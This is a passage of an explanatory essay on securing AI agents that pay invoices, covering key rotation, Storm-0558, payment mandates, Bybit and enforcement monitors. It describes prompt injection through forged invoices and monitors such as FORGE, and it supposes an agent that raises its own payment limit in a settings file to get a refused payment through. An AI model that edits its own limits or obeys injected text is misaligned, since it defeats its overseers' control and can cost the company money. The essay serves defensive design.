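2. Over the next five days the payment service fetches the list and begins to accept both keys.
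3. On Monday the finance system signs the new week's grant with the new key and stops using the old one.
4. It had signed one other grant the Friday before, valid for a week. When that grant has expired, it removes the old key from the list.
5. Within a day the payment service fetches the shorter list and refuses the old key.

These steps follow SPIFFE's rules for trust domains that accept each other's identities. An operator must publish a new key before signing with it, and should do so three to five refresh intervals ahead. The refresh interval here is one day, so five days is the upper end of that recommendation. The operator should remove an old key only when no valid credential signed with it remains.

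The payment service refuses valid grants if the finance system signs with the new key before the payment service has it, or removes the old key while grants signed with it should still work. Suppliers complain about both mistakes within hours. If the finance system never removes the old key, nothing visibly goes wrong until a thief uses it. Many verifiers also fetch the list again when they see an unknown key, which speeds up step 2. This doesn't help with step 5, because a key the verifier already has doesn't trigger a new fetch.

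The refresh interval therefore limits how quickly a domain can rotate or withdraw a key. SPIFFE's standard for bundles, the key lists that stand for trust domains, gives an example in which clients check for changes every 28 days. The domain's first certificate is valid for 90 days, and the domain publishes a second one 45 days before the first expires, which is only 1.6 intervals. Three intervals would take 84 of the 90 days. A client that follows the example could also keep accepting a stolen key for up to 28 days after the domain withdraws it. The interval is only a hint, so some clients may check less often. If a domain states no interval, the standard recommends a short one, such as five minutes.

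In an emergency, a domain can publish an empty list, and programs must then reject every credential from that domain. The standard also recommends giving each new version of the list a higher sequence number, so that programs can recognise an outdated copy.

### How long a stolen key works

Suppose the finance system now issues grants that last 15 minutes, which the agent renews as it works, and the payment service keeps its copy of the key list for 24 hours. A thief breaks in at noon on Monday, and the company notices at noon on Thursday.

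If the thief copied only a grant and it is a bearer token, it works for at most 15 minutes. If the thief copied the agent's key, they can renew grants in the agent's name until Thursday noon, when the finance system stops issuing them. The last grant expires at 12:15, after 72 hours and 15 minutes.

If the thief copied the finance system's signing key, the company removes the matching key from its list on Thursday at noon. The payment service may have fetched the list a minute earlier, in which case it accepts forged grants until almost noon on Friday:

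72 hours until the company notices + 24 hours until the copy expires = 96 hours

The 15-minute lifetime has no effect on this sum. Whenever a forged grant expires, the thief signs another.

| Change to the example | Longest time that forged grants work |
|---|---|
| None | 96 hours |
| Grants last 5 minutes instead of 15 | 96 hours |
| The payment service fetches keys every 5 minutes | 72 hours 5 minutes |
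| The company notices after one day | 48 hours |
| The company notices after one day, and the service fetches keys every 5 minutes | 24 hours 5 minutes |
| The company never notices, but replaces its key every 30 days | About 31 days |

The last row holds only if the thief cannot also steal the next key. An intruder who still has access to the finance system after a rotation can copy the new key.

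A verifier can also enforce a maximum lifetime for grants, such as 15 minutes. This does little against a thief who has copied the key, because the thief can keep signing new grants. It helps more against an intruder who could make a hardware module sign grants for an hour and then lost access, because without the limit, one grant from that hour could last for years. The intruder could still use the hour to sign grants with future start times, and 35,040 consecutive 15-minute grants would cover a year. The signing service prevents this only if it sets the start time itself, from its own clock.

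### The 2016 key in the Storm-0558 intrusion

In May and June 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several investigators link to the Chinese government, read the mail of 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts. It took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The group signed its own access tokens with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts.

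Microsoft rotated the keys of its enterprise identity system automatically, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021, after a large cloud outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys entirely. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but it had no alarm for old keys, so its services still accepted that key in May 2023, 26 months later.

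The assumption that only Microsoft held the signing key failed when the group obtained it. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses but had not established how or when this happened by the time the Board finished its review. In September 2023 Microsoft said publicly that the most probable source was a crash dump, a file that a failing program leaves behind. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the post until March 2024. Microsoft believes, without specific evidence, that the theft is connected to the group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before the group obtained it.

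The right-issuer assumption also failed. A consumer key should open only consumer mailboxes. Customers had asked for a single address listing the signing keys of both the consumer and enterprise systems, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software libraries that had to distinguish the two kinds of key. Enterprise mail therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. As with the missing tenant check in Entra, the signature was valid, but the verifier did not check which accounts the key was valid for. The Board identified no role for the other two assumptions. Microsoft had not written the forged tokens, so its intent was not at issue, and it found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system.

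The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, 31 days after the first known access. The next day it saw several alerts from a rule its own staff had written and contacted Microsoft. The rule used a log of mailbox access that only customers with a premium licence could see. The Board's timeline dates Microsoft's invalidation of the key to 24 June, but its discovery of the forged tokens to 26 June. Microsoft then cleared stored copies of related data in other systems, because withdrawing the key did not end access those systems had already granted. The group switched to phishing almost immediately, which Microsoft took as a sign that the measures had worked. Legitimate systems no longer signed with the withdrawn key, so investigators could identify any token with its signature as a forgery.

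The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable. The 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued manual rotation, finished the move to automatic rotation or set an alarm for ageing keys. Without the library error, no enterprise customer would have lost mail. Microsoft says it has corrected the error in updated libraries. It announced a wider security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, and reported in September 2024 that both identity systems now create, store and automatically rotate their token-signing keys in hardware modules. These changes address the stalled rotation and the storage of keys, but they don't explain how the group got the old key.

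### Checking offline or asking the issuer

Most of the verifiers described so far work offline, testing a grant with keys they already have. The Board recommended that cloud providers add an online check, in which the provider records every token it issues in a database and its services accept only recorded tokens. Google had rebuilt its identity system to rely on such tokens as far as possible, after an earlier attack on its own network. In the invoice example, a thief with the finance system's signing key could still produce a valid signature, but the finance system would have no record of the grant unless the thief could also write to the database. The record also makes revocation quick, because the finance system only has to mark a grant as cancelled.

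With an online check, the payment service cannot pay anyone while the finance system is down, and the issuer learns about every payment as it happens. The Board notes that outside services relying on a provider's identity system cannot use the provider's database in this way. An OAuth extension lets a verifier ask the issuer whether a token is still active, but only where the issuer offers it.

The choice between online and offline checks depends largely on how many actions there are and how much each could cost. The invoice agent makes 20 payments a week, so checking each one online takes 20 requests. Fetching the key list every five minutes takes 2,016 requests a week and still leaves a gap between fetches. For payments of up to 2,000 euros, the online check is easily worth making, since an outage at worst delays a supplier's payment. A service that approves thousands of small requests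 a second has better reason to check offline, perhaps asking the issuer only about the largest ones. Issuers can also send verifiers a warning when a credential becomes risky, and the Board recommends the Shared Signals and Events standard for this.

Both methods need a rule for a broken connection. If the payment service keeps using its last copy of the key list whenever it can't fetch a new one, a thief who has the old key and can block the connection can go on using that key indefinitely. The copy therefore needs a maximum age, after which the service stops paying.

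### Replacing a trust anchor

An issuer can change a key list because something else authenticates the list, such as the web certificate of the server that publishes it. If the payment service has pinned the finance department's key as a trust anchor, nothing else authenticates that key, so the department can't replace it this way.

Suppose a thief has copied the matching signing key. The department signs its new verification key with the old signing key and sends it to the payment service. The thief does the same with a verification key of their own. Both signatures verify, so the payment service cannot tell which message came from the department. If the thief's message arrives first, the service drops the old key and rejects the department's message.

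A message that only withdraws an anchor key is much less dangerous than one that replaces it. A thief who has the key could send a withdrawal too, but the payment service would then refuse grants until an administrator intervened. A verifier can therefore safely obey a withdrawal signed with a stolen anchor key, but not a replacement.

A system can safely use an old key to authenticate its replacement if nobody has stolen the old key, and some systems do this routinely. SPIFFE allows a server that publishes a trust domain's keys to prove its identity with those same keys. An administrator gives the client the first list of keys, and the client checks each later connection against the latest list it has. But a thief who had the domain's signing key and could redirect the client's traffic could pose as the server and supply a false list. A client that was switched off for the whole period when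 the old and new keys were both listed would no longer recognise the server, and somebody would have to give it a new list by hand.

One defence against theft is to keep the root key offline. The finance department stores this key, its anchor key, in a device that never connects to a network, and takes the device out of the safe a few times a year to sign certificates for the working keys, which sign the grants. If a thief copies a working key, the department uses the root key to revoke it and certify another, without changing the payment service's settings. The root key is much harder to steal because it is so rarely in use. Revocation is slower because somebody has to open the safe, and news of it must still reach the payment service.

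The other answer is a separate management key. Reddy and Wallace describe a trust anchor manager, a party that is responsible for the contents of a verifier's store of anchors and has its own anchor in that store. The payment service would then hold one key that can permit supplier payments and another that can only add or remove anchors. If a thief steals the payment key, the holder of the management key replaces it. Reddy and Wallace require that recovery work without setting up the whole store again, even if the stolen key is the manager's own, which implies another key or procedure in reserve.

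A thief who has saved a genuine management message that installed a since-stolen key could send it again to reinstall the key after its removal. The receiving program must be able to recognise such repeats. Some devices have no reliable clock, so Reddy and Wallace ask for a method that doesn't need one. Numbering the messages is enough. A manager can also lose control of the store by delegating all its powers to somebody who then removes the manager from it.

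Even with these arrangements, each verifier needs at least one manager's key from its initial setup, and someone usually checks that key by hand. If 40 services in the company have pinned the finance department's key without such an arrangement, an administrator must change the settings of all 40 after a theft, and the thief can use the key at each service until its settings are changed.

### When the algorithm has to go

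A key can become unsafe without anyone stealing it. In RSA, a long-established signature method, the verification key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the primes can calculate the signing key. If somebody finds a much faster way to work them out, the assumption that only the issuer holds the signing key weakens for every RSA key of a given length at once. Rotating to another key of the same kind doesn't help, so the issuer has to move to longer keys or another algorithm, and verifiers have to stop accepting the old kind.

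In November 2026, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the computation needed to attack 1024-bit RSA, as Kovacs reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (2026). Keys of this length are already obsolete, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The first result concerns padding, fixed data that a signer adds to a message to prevent forgery. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a Russian news report, padding gives no protection if an attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. The new attack improves on the best earlier one by a factor of 1,600 and takes less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to find the key's primes. The second result reduces the average computation for each additional key by a factor of 30 when an attacker targets many keys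 together.

Issuers generally sign a short digest of a grant, which leaves an attacker little control over the signed block, so the second result probably matters more for permission systems. A payment service that still accepts 1024-bit keys from a few old clients makes all of those clients easier to attack. In September, an Anthropic engineer used the company's Claude model to help break a shorter key, an 896-bit RSA challenge, which took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

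Newer algorithms can fail too. HAWK was a candidate signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that significantly weakens it. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that Claude worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and, for the smallest test version of HAWK, reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

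On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies describe no immediate threat to the public and say that NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. Both are bringing the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. They have not published their methods, and the statement does not name the affected algorithms. Operators therefore cannot tell from the statement whether a particular kind of signing key is at risk, and have to prepare to replace any of the older kinds.

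Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to speed up the same move. Its requests included an inventory of every place that relies on public-key algorithms and signatures, and spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. According to The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, new national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and the federal deadline for completing the change has moved from 2035 to 2030.

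Keys and algorithms are hardest to replace when they are built into hardware. Some devices use a built-in verification key or algorithm to check their own system software. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports the NSA's warning that these may be difficult to update during a device's life. A company that buys such a device with an old algorithm may have to replace the device to replace the key.

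An algorithm change follows the same steps as a key rotation, except that verifiers need new software as well as a new key. Under SPIFFE's bundle standard, a client must ignore any key of a type it doesn't know, and must reject all of a domain's credentials if no usable key remains. If the finance system switched algorithms before the payment service updated its software, payments would stop, but no forged grant would pass. The greater danger is leaving the old algorithm switched on for convenience, because an attacker who can forge its signatures will use one, however strong the new algorithm is.

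During the transition, an issuer can sign each grant twice, with algorithms based on different mathematics. The payment service must then require both signatures, because if it accepted either one, an attacker would need to break only the weaker algorithm. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer at MIT, recommended hybrid schemes of this general kind after Anthropic published research on 30 November that slightly lowered its long-term confidence in two of the new standards.

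Adversaries can record encrypted messages today and read them once a method for breaking the encryption exists, but a forged grant is useless once verifiers stop accepting its signature algorithm. But old signed records remain vulnerable. If the company relies on a signed grant from 2026 to prove in 2032 who permitted a payment, and the algorithm has been broken in the meantime, anyone could have forged that grant and backdated it.

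## Whether a signed grant says what the person meant

Suppose the finance director signs Monday's grant with a key that nobody has copied or withdrawn. The payment service can check the signature to confirm that the director's key signed the grant. This check does not test the faithful-grant assumption, which is that the limits in the grant are the ones the director meant.

### From signed bytes to a person's wishes

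Four more things have to be true before the payment service can say that the director wanted these limits:

1. The director saw the terms. If the accounts agent drafts the grant and the director clicks "approve" in an email without opening the file, the signature is genuine, but the director has agreed to nothing in particular.
2. The display was true. A web page might show a limit of 2,000 euros while the file contains 20,000.
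3. The terms were specific enough. "Approved suppliers" could mean a list of names or a list of bank accounts, and "pay the routine invoices" leaves the agent to decide what is routine.
4. Nothing changed between the display and the signature. The page may show the right file, and a malicious program may then pass a different one to the device that signs.

Even when all four are true, a director can make a bad decision, such as approving a supplier that turns out to be fraudulent. The grant still matches what the director meant, and the error is an ordinary business mistake.

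### Trusted displays

A trusted display is a screen, with the software behind it, that the agent cannot alter and that takes the terms it shows from the same data the person's key will sign. It deals with the second and fourth conditions and makes the first more likely. A confirmation box inside the agent's chat window meets neither requirement, because the agent may control both the text in the box and the file.

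A passkey prompt comes close to a trusted display, but it doesn't show the terms of the grant. A passkey is a signing key that stays on a person's phone or computer and works only after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. At sign-in it signs a random number from the website together with data that identifies the site. The prompt on the phone normally shows the site's name but not an amount such as 2,000 euros. The amount appears only on the web page, which may be on a laptop that the agent operates. A website can put a digest of the payment into the random number so that the signature covers the payment, but the person still has to trust the page to describe that payment correctly. The World Wide Web Consortium's Secure Payment Confirmation partly solves this problem. The browser itself shows the payee and the amount, and the passkey signs both.

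Identity providers can also push a request to a registered phone. The OpenID Foundation's standard for this is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). If the accounts agent needed the clerk's approval for the packaging invoice, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the identity provider a request that names the clerk and can include a short message, such as "Pay packaging supplier 1,450 euros".
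2. The provider sends the request to the clerk's phone.
3. The clerk reads it and approves or refuses.
4. If the clerk approves, the provider issues a token to the agent's software.

The agent cannot access the phone, so it cannot press the button. But the agent's side writes the message in step 1, so a hijacked agent could request a token worth 14,500 euros while keeping the message the same. The provider can prevent this by accepting the amount and payee as separate fields and using them to generate both the text on the phone and the limits in the token.

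European payment rules require a link of this kind. A 2018 European Commission regulation requires banks to show the amount and the payee when a customer confirms an online payment, and the confirmation code must be specific to both. If either changes afterwards, the code becomes invalid. The bank must also protect the information on its way to the customer's screen. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the named payees. These rules don't help if the customer has the wrong account number for the right name. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area must therefore compare the name and account number before the customer confirms a transfer. Companies that submit payments in bulk may opt out, but they then lose a check that could catch a forged invoice that combines an approved supplier's name with a thief's account number.

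Password managers have begun to ask for confirmation in a similar way. According to Biometric Update's *Delegated identity stack emerges for AI agents to authenticate, act and pay*, when Anthropic's Claude needs to log in to a website, 1Password shows the user which credential Claude is requesting and why, and asks for a fingerprint or face scan before filling it in. 1Password can look up the credential's name itself, but the reason is harder to check, and the prompt doesn't cover what Claude does after logging in.

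### What a person signs in a payment mandate

Payment companies have designed grants, called mandates, for agents that shop. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance for standardisation. Version 0.2, described in *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker. The agent drafts two mandates, one for the merchant about the goods and one for the payment firms about the money. A "trusted surface" then shows them to the customer, obtains consent and has them signed. The core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol*, forbids the trusted surface from using a language model.

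Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, describes a related scheme developed with Google. The customer's card provider first signs a credential that contains the public key of the customer's device. After a biometric check, the customer signs the instructions with that device. In both schemes, what the customer signs depends on whether they are present for the purchase.

| | Customer present | Customer absent |
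|---|---|---|
| Customer signs, AP2 | The exact basket, payee and amount | Limits, and the agent's public key |
| Customer signs, Mastercard | The final basket and payment, valid for about 15 minutes | Limits and the agent's public key, valid for 24 hours to 30 days |
| Agent signs | Nothing | The final purchase, alongside the customer's signed limits |

When the customer will be absent for the purchase, AP2 has the agent first restate its interpretation of the request, and the customer confirms this before leaving. In Mastercard's scheme, the agent's own signature on the final purchase is valid for about five minutes.

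Several parties then make different checks. Under AP2, the merchant checks that the basket is the one it offered and falls within the customer's limits. The credential provider, such as the customer's digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before releasing anything the agent can pay with, and the card network may check it too. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this basket. All of them must use ordinary code for these checks and refuse if they meet a limit they do not understand.

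AP2 also allows the company that provides the agent to sign instead of the customer. The provider shows the customer the terms, obtains consent and signs with its own key. Verifiers must then rely on the provider's claim that the customer saw anything, so the first two conditions depend entirely on the provider. The protocol requires the provider to keep its key out of the agent's reach. Visa's protocol for agents focuses instead on identifying the agent, which signs its request to the merchant. Further signatures help the merchant recognise the customer.

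Even a wallet outside the agent's control can show the person one amount and sign for another. In AP2's example of a request to a wallet, the agent sends two objects. One contains the text for the confirmation screen, with a merchant's name and "USD 150.00", and the other contains the mandates to sign, with an amount of 15,000 cents. The wallet has to check that they match. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could get it to display 150 dollars and sign for 1,500.

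Some instructions are too vague to check a purchase against. In October 2026, American Express published a scheme called Intent Intelligence, in which a customer approves instructions such as the merchant and maximum budget, and later steps check the purchase against them. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the scheme had no live integrations at that point. American Express also promises to protect cardholders from agents' errors in future. The terms in its *The next generation of commerce* cover purchases that deviate from the customer's authenticated instructions, but warn that claims may fail where the intent is subjective, and give "best" and "really nice" as examples. Mastercard makes a similar division inside the mandate, where software enforces limits on amount, payee and merchant, but product name, brand, colour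 and size are only descriptive. A customer who asked for blue shoes and got red ones would have a record of the request, but the colour field would not have blocked the purchase.

### The invoice grant as a mandate

The finance department could write Monday's grant as an AP2 payment mandate for use in its absence, with the agent's public key inside:

| Limit in the grant | How AP2 expresses it |
|---|---|
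| At most 2,000 euros per invoice | An amount range with a maximum of 200,000 cents |
| Approved suppliers only | A list of allowed payees, each with an identifier, a name and optionally a website |
| 20 payments | A recurrence rule, on demand, with at most 20 uses |
| Valid until Friday | An expiry time |

On Wednesday the agent signs a second mandate to pay the packaging supplier 1,450 euros and presents both mandates. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the payment with each limit. The translation of what the person meant into those limits can go wrong in three places, even though it looks exact.

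First, the two sides may read the amount in different units. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, yet the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50 dollars. If the department wrote 200,000 cents, meaning 2,000 euros, and a programmer had built the payment service from the example, the service would read the same signed number as a limit of 200,000 euros per invoice. If instead the department wrote 2,000 in euros and the service read it as cents, the limit would be 20 euros and the suppliers would complain.

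The second is the supplier. AP2's standard description of a payee has no field for a bank account, because the protocol was developed around card payments to merchants. If the payment service takes the account number from the invoice, a thief using the approved supplier's name gets paid. To prevent this, the service has to look up the supplier's identifier in a record that invoices can't change, or the department has to define an extra limit that names the accounts. Zhou and Zhang write more generally in their survey that a trusted directory may supply evidence about who the authorised recipient is, whereas a retrieved document supplies facts and gains no authority by entering the agent's context.

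The third is the number of payments. If two payment firms each accept the mandate and neither sees the other's records, the agent can make 40 payments. In 2026 EMVCo, the body that manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft framework for "Intent Services", a shared layer in which payment firms could register a customer's instructions and look up their current state. The draft mentions recurring purchases and cumulative budgets as cases that may need this layer. Every payment would then depend on one more party.

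### Bybit, where the display was false

A false display can lead people to sign something they didn't intend. In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the approvers saw a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the instruction they signed gave the attackers control of one of those wallets.

Trail of Bits had at first suspected the approvers' devices. In an interim report later that month, Sygnia, a security firm that Bybit hired, instead traced the attack to malicious code in the web interface of Safe, which supplied the wallet software. The code altered the transaction while the approvers were signing it. Sygnia found no sign of a break-in at Bybit.

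Four of the five assumptions held. The approvers had the right to approve transfers, they kept control of their keys, the keys were current, and the program on the blockchain checked the signatures correctly. The fifth assumption, that the grant was faithful to what the approvers meant, failed because their screens showed them one thing and they signed another.

Approvers can protect themselves by checking the data on a second device that runs software from another supplier, provided it shows the data in a form they can understand. Hardware wallets have their own small screen, but for complicated instructions many show only a string of code, which people approve without being able to read it. The finance director's grant is easier to check because its four limits fit on a phone screen in plain words. Limits on the trust anchor also reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. If the anchor caps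 each invoice at 5,000 euros, a director who unknowingly signs a grant for 200,000 has authorised at most 5,000 per invoice.

### A standing grant or a confirmation each time

A company can ask a person to confirm every payment, or to sign one grant for the week and let the agent decide within it. A person who confirms each payment sees the payee and the amount. Signing a weekly grant means predicting which payments will come up, and the agent interprets whatever the grant leaves open.

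People have limited attention for confirming requests. At one minute each, confirming 20 invoices a week takes 20 minutes. Confirming 2,000 requests a week would take more than 33 hours, and whoever had to do it would soon stop reading them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that relying on CIBA for human consent cannot scale to the speed of autonomous agents.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it changes files or runs most commands. In 2025 the company warned that constant requests can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. In 2026 it reported that users approve 93% of the requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove that people stopped reading. But a person who has approved many requests in a row is poorly prepared for the one that is wrong.

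Those who favour rules fixed in advance reply that fatigue doesn't affect rules. AP2 relies on the signed limits to bound the loss if an attacker talks an agent into a bad purchase. For the invoice agent the bound is 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 euros, payable only to approved suppliers. Rules can also remove most permission requests. Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, an isolated area where it may act freely, cut them by 84% in internal use. European payment law has an older example of this. A customer can confirm once that a payee belongs on a list of trusted beneficiaries, and the bank may then skip the confirmation for later payments to that payee.

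The rules are hard to write because the agent works out its route only as it goes. Zhou and Zhang also note that software that translates written policies into rules is correct only if the rules preserve the restriction the policy's author intended. A standing grant can also go out of date. If the company drops a supplier on Tuesday but the grant still lists Monday's suppliers, the agent can pay that supplier on Wednesday. Confirmations have a milder version of this problem, because circumstances can change while an approved action waits in a queue.

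Several designs therefore use fixed rules for ordinary cases and ask a person about the rest. Zhou and Zhang describe Janus, which checks calls against lasting rules and passes those the rules do not approve to an assistant that can consult the user. SUDP, another system in their survey, ties each approval to a standardised description of one operation, and a separate program that holds the credentials carries out only the operation that matches the description. In AP2, a merchant that cannot tell whether a purchase meets the customer's limits can return an error and bring the customer back to approve the exact basket.

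The invoice agent's standing grant would cover payments to known suppliers at bank accounts the company has paid before. The payment service would ask the clerk to confirm any new account number, whatever the amount, and show the old number next to the new one. Such changes are rare enough that the clerk could phone the supplier before answering.

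## Whether the machine running the check can be trusted

Asking the clerk to confirm a new account number protects the company only if the payment service compares every account number with its records. The sound-host assumption is that the computer running this check always runs it correctly. On an unsound host, someone can change the rules or the program that applies them, an action can reach the bank without being checked, or the machine can lose track of what it has already allowed.

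### Five places for the check

An enforcement point is where software allows or blocks an action. The company could enforce the limits on its invoice agent at any of five points.

| Enforcement point | What must stay uncompromised | What can go round it | Information about the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | The model's reasoning, whatever text it reads | Any action the model chooses to take | Everything in the model's context |
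| The program that runs the agent | That program, its settings and any account that can change them | Scripts that an approved command starts, and other software on the machine | The conversation and every tool call |
| A separate process or sandbox on the same machine | The operating system, the administrator's account and the sandbox's settings | Whatever the sandbox leaves open, such as an approved website | Files and connections, but rarely the reason for them |
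| A gateway on another machine | The gateway, its credentials and the network rules | Any route to the service that avoids the gateway | The requests that arrive, and whatever the agent's machine reports |
| The service that owns the resource | The service and its records | Another entrance to the same service | Balances, past payments and every other holder's requests |

The lower rows depend less on the agent's machine, but the software there has less information about what the agent is doing and why.

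If the company relies on the model's judgement, the 2,000-euro limit is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, and a forged invoice can contain text that contradicts it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares such instructions with FORGE, a monitor that runs outside the model. An agent told not to leak data sent secret merger plans to an attacker in all five trials, but never did so under FORGE. Those trials used a small model from 2025, and stronger models resist more attacks. On the larger AgentDojo benchmark, FORGE cut the attackers' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%.

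The program that runs the agent, often called the harness, assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, so a check there can use the whole conversation. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that plugs into three such programs without changing their code. It applies the same rules in all three, but it can stop a call only if the program allows a veto. If the program only reports its calls, the check can only record the problem. Even a veto covers only the call itself. If the invoice agent asks to run a script, the check has the text of the command, but the script can start other programs or contact remote services without making another tool call.

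A sandbox moves the barrier into the operating system, which can apply it to the script too. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One barrier limits the files and folders the agent can reach, and another limits its network connections. Neither depends on the model following an instruction. But Anthropic's documentation warns that permission to connect applies to a whole destination, not only to the intended operation. If the sandbox lets the invoice agent visit the bank's website to download statements, the agent can also reach the page for making transfers.

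A gateway on another machine, like the one in AgentCap, can hold the bank credential itself. An intruder on the agent's machine then has to send payment requests through the gateway, which has its own copy of the rules. This works only if the network blocks every other route to the bank and the agent's machine has no second copy of the credential. The gateway can easily check an amount, but to find out whether an account number came from an email, it has to rely on information from the agent's machine, which an intruder there can falsify.

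The payment service receives every request for the money it holds, whichever program sends it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the check belongs at the operation that touches the resource, because a confirmation box built around one tool has no effect on a different tool that reaches the same resource. Agent libOS applies this inside the software that runs the agent, and a check at the payment service takes the idea one step further. The service still has to run the check on every interface it offers. Microsoft's directory service, for example, had an older interface that skipped the tenant check.

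### What four designs take for granted

FORGE, AGATE, Agent libOS and Agentao all place their checks in or around the program that runs the agent. Agentao, a runtime for agents on a user's own machine (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), allows or refuses each tool call, or asks a person. Each design comes with a statement of its trusted computing base (TCB), the parts that must work for its guarantees to hold.

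| Design | Parts that must work | Changes to the check itself |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE | The code that intercepts actions, the record of which event influenced which, and the monitor | No policy may permit "actions which can compromise the TCB, including modifications to the policy or process state" |
| AGATE | "the judgment kernel, adapters, declarations, approval and provenance state, and evidence store", and the parts of the harness they rely on | "modification of defense declarations, configuration, or state" without authority counts as an attack |
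| Agent libOS | The runtime and its approved modules, "the Python interpreter, the storage backend, and the host OS" | An agent that changes its own tools or skills gains no authority over existing resources |
| Agentao | "the host application and the runtime enforcement mechanism", on an operating system that works as documented | No defence against "a fully compromised host system, kernel, or operating-system account" |

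These lists are much longer than the small, fully testable mechanism that Anderson asked for in 1972. Agent libOS also trusts its graphical interface, and the outside software packages the interface uses, whenever the interface is switched on. It runs the local tool servers it starts as ordinary programs under the host's account, so installing one means trusting it with whatever that account can reach. AGATE's list leaves out most of the harness, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the design still needs the harness to intercept calls, deliver genuine approvals and protect the rule files.

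In all four designs, no permitted action may change the policy, the monitor or the monitor's records, though FORGE excludes such actions most explicitly. Call the policy on Monday P₀ and the policy in force at the agent's nth action Pₙ. A working monitor guarantees that action n satisfies Pₙ, but the company wants it to satisfy P₀. If no permitted action can change the policy, every Pₙ equals P₀ and the two guarantees are the same. If even one permitted action edits the policy, the monitor can work perfectly and still enforce rules that nobody at the company chose. Changing the monitor or its records also breaks the guarantee, because the monitor then no longer applies P₀ correctly.

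Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy respects this exclusion, so whoever writes the policy must ensure that it does. They also require the monitor to intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, as Anderson also required, and to receive facts that describe events faithfully. FORGE records which messages and documents may have influenced each action. An extra entry in that record can cause a needless refusal, but if an entry is missing, the policy cannot account for that influence.

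### An agent that can edit its own limits

Many agents run on a person's computer, under that person's account. Operating systems mostly grant access to files by account, so an invoice agent that a clerk starts can change any file the clerk can. Those files often include the agent's own permission settings.

Suppose the harness reads the 2,000-euro limit from a settings file in the clerk's home folder, and it refuses a payment of 2,600 euros. The agent is allowed to edit files because it fills in spreadsheets, so it raises the limit to 3,000. The harness allows the edit and then the payment, and each decision is correct under the rules in force at that moment. This can happen without an attacker, because to a model working on the task, the refusal may look like a configuration error and the edit like a repair.

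A check stored where the agent can write works only while the agent leaves it alone. Such a check still prevents accidents, and most models usually follow it. But forbidding the file-editing tool to open the settings file adds little if the agent can also run commands, because a command can change the same file. The payment count and the program that reads the settings are equally exposed, and one program can normally stop another that runs under the same account.

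Administrators can keep an agent's permission rules in a file that the agent's account doesn't own. Claude Code reads settings from the user's home folder and the project folder, but managed settings that an administrator installs in a system folder take precedence. The agent can read these settings but can't change them unless it can act as the administrator. This protects the rules, but not necessarily the program that applies them. If the user's account can start a different program that never reads the file, the limits don't apply to that program.

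If the monitor runs under a separate account from the agent, the operating system prevents the agent from changing the monitor's files, reading its memory or stopping it. Someone with administrator rights has to set this up. The protection fails if the agent can use those rights too, for instance because the clerk's laptop lets the clerk run commands as administrator without a password.

A sandbox gives the agent's commands fewer rights than the account they run under. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally lets commands write in the project folder but keeps its own settings in that folder read-only. The sandbox has to restrict every program that a command starts, and the agent must not be able to interfere with the software that sets up the sandbox.

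| Arrangement | What it protects | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
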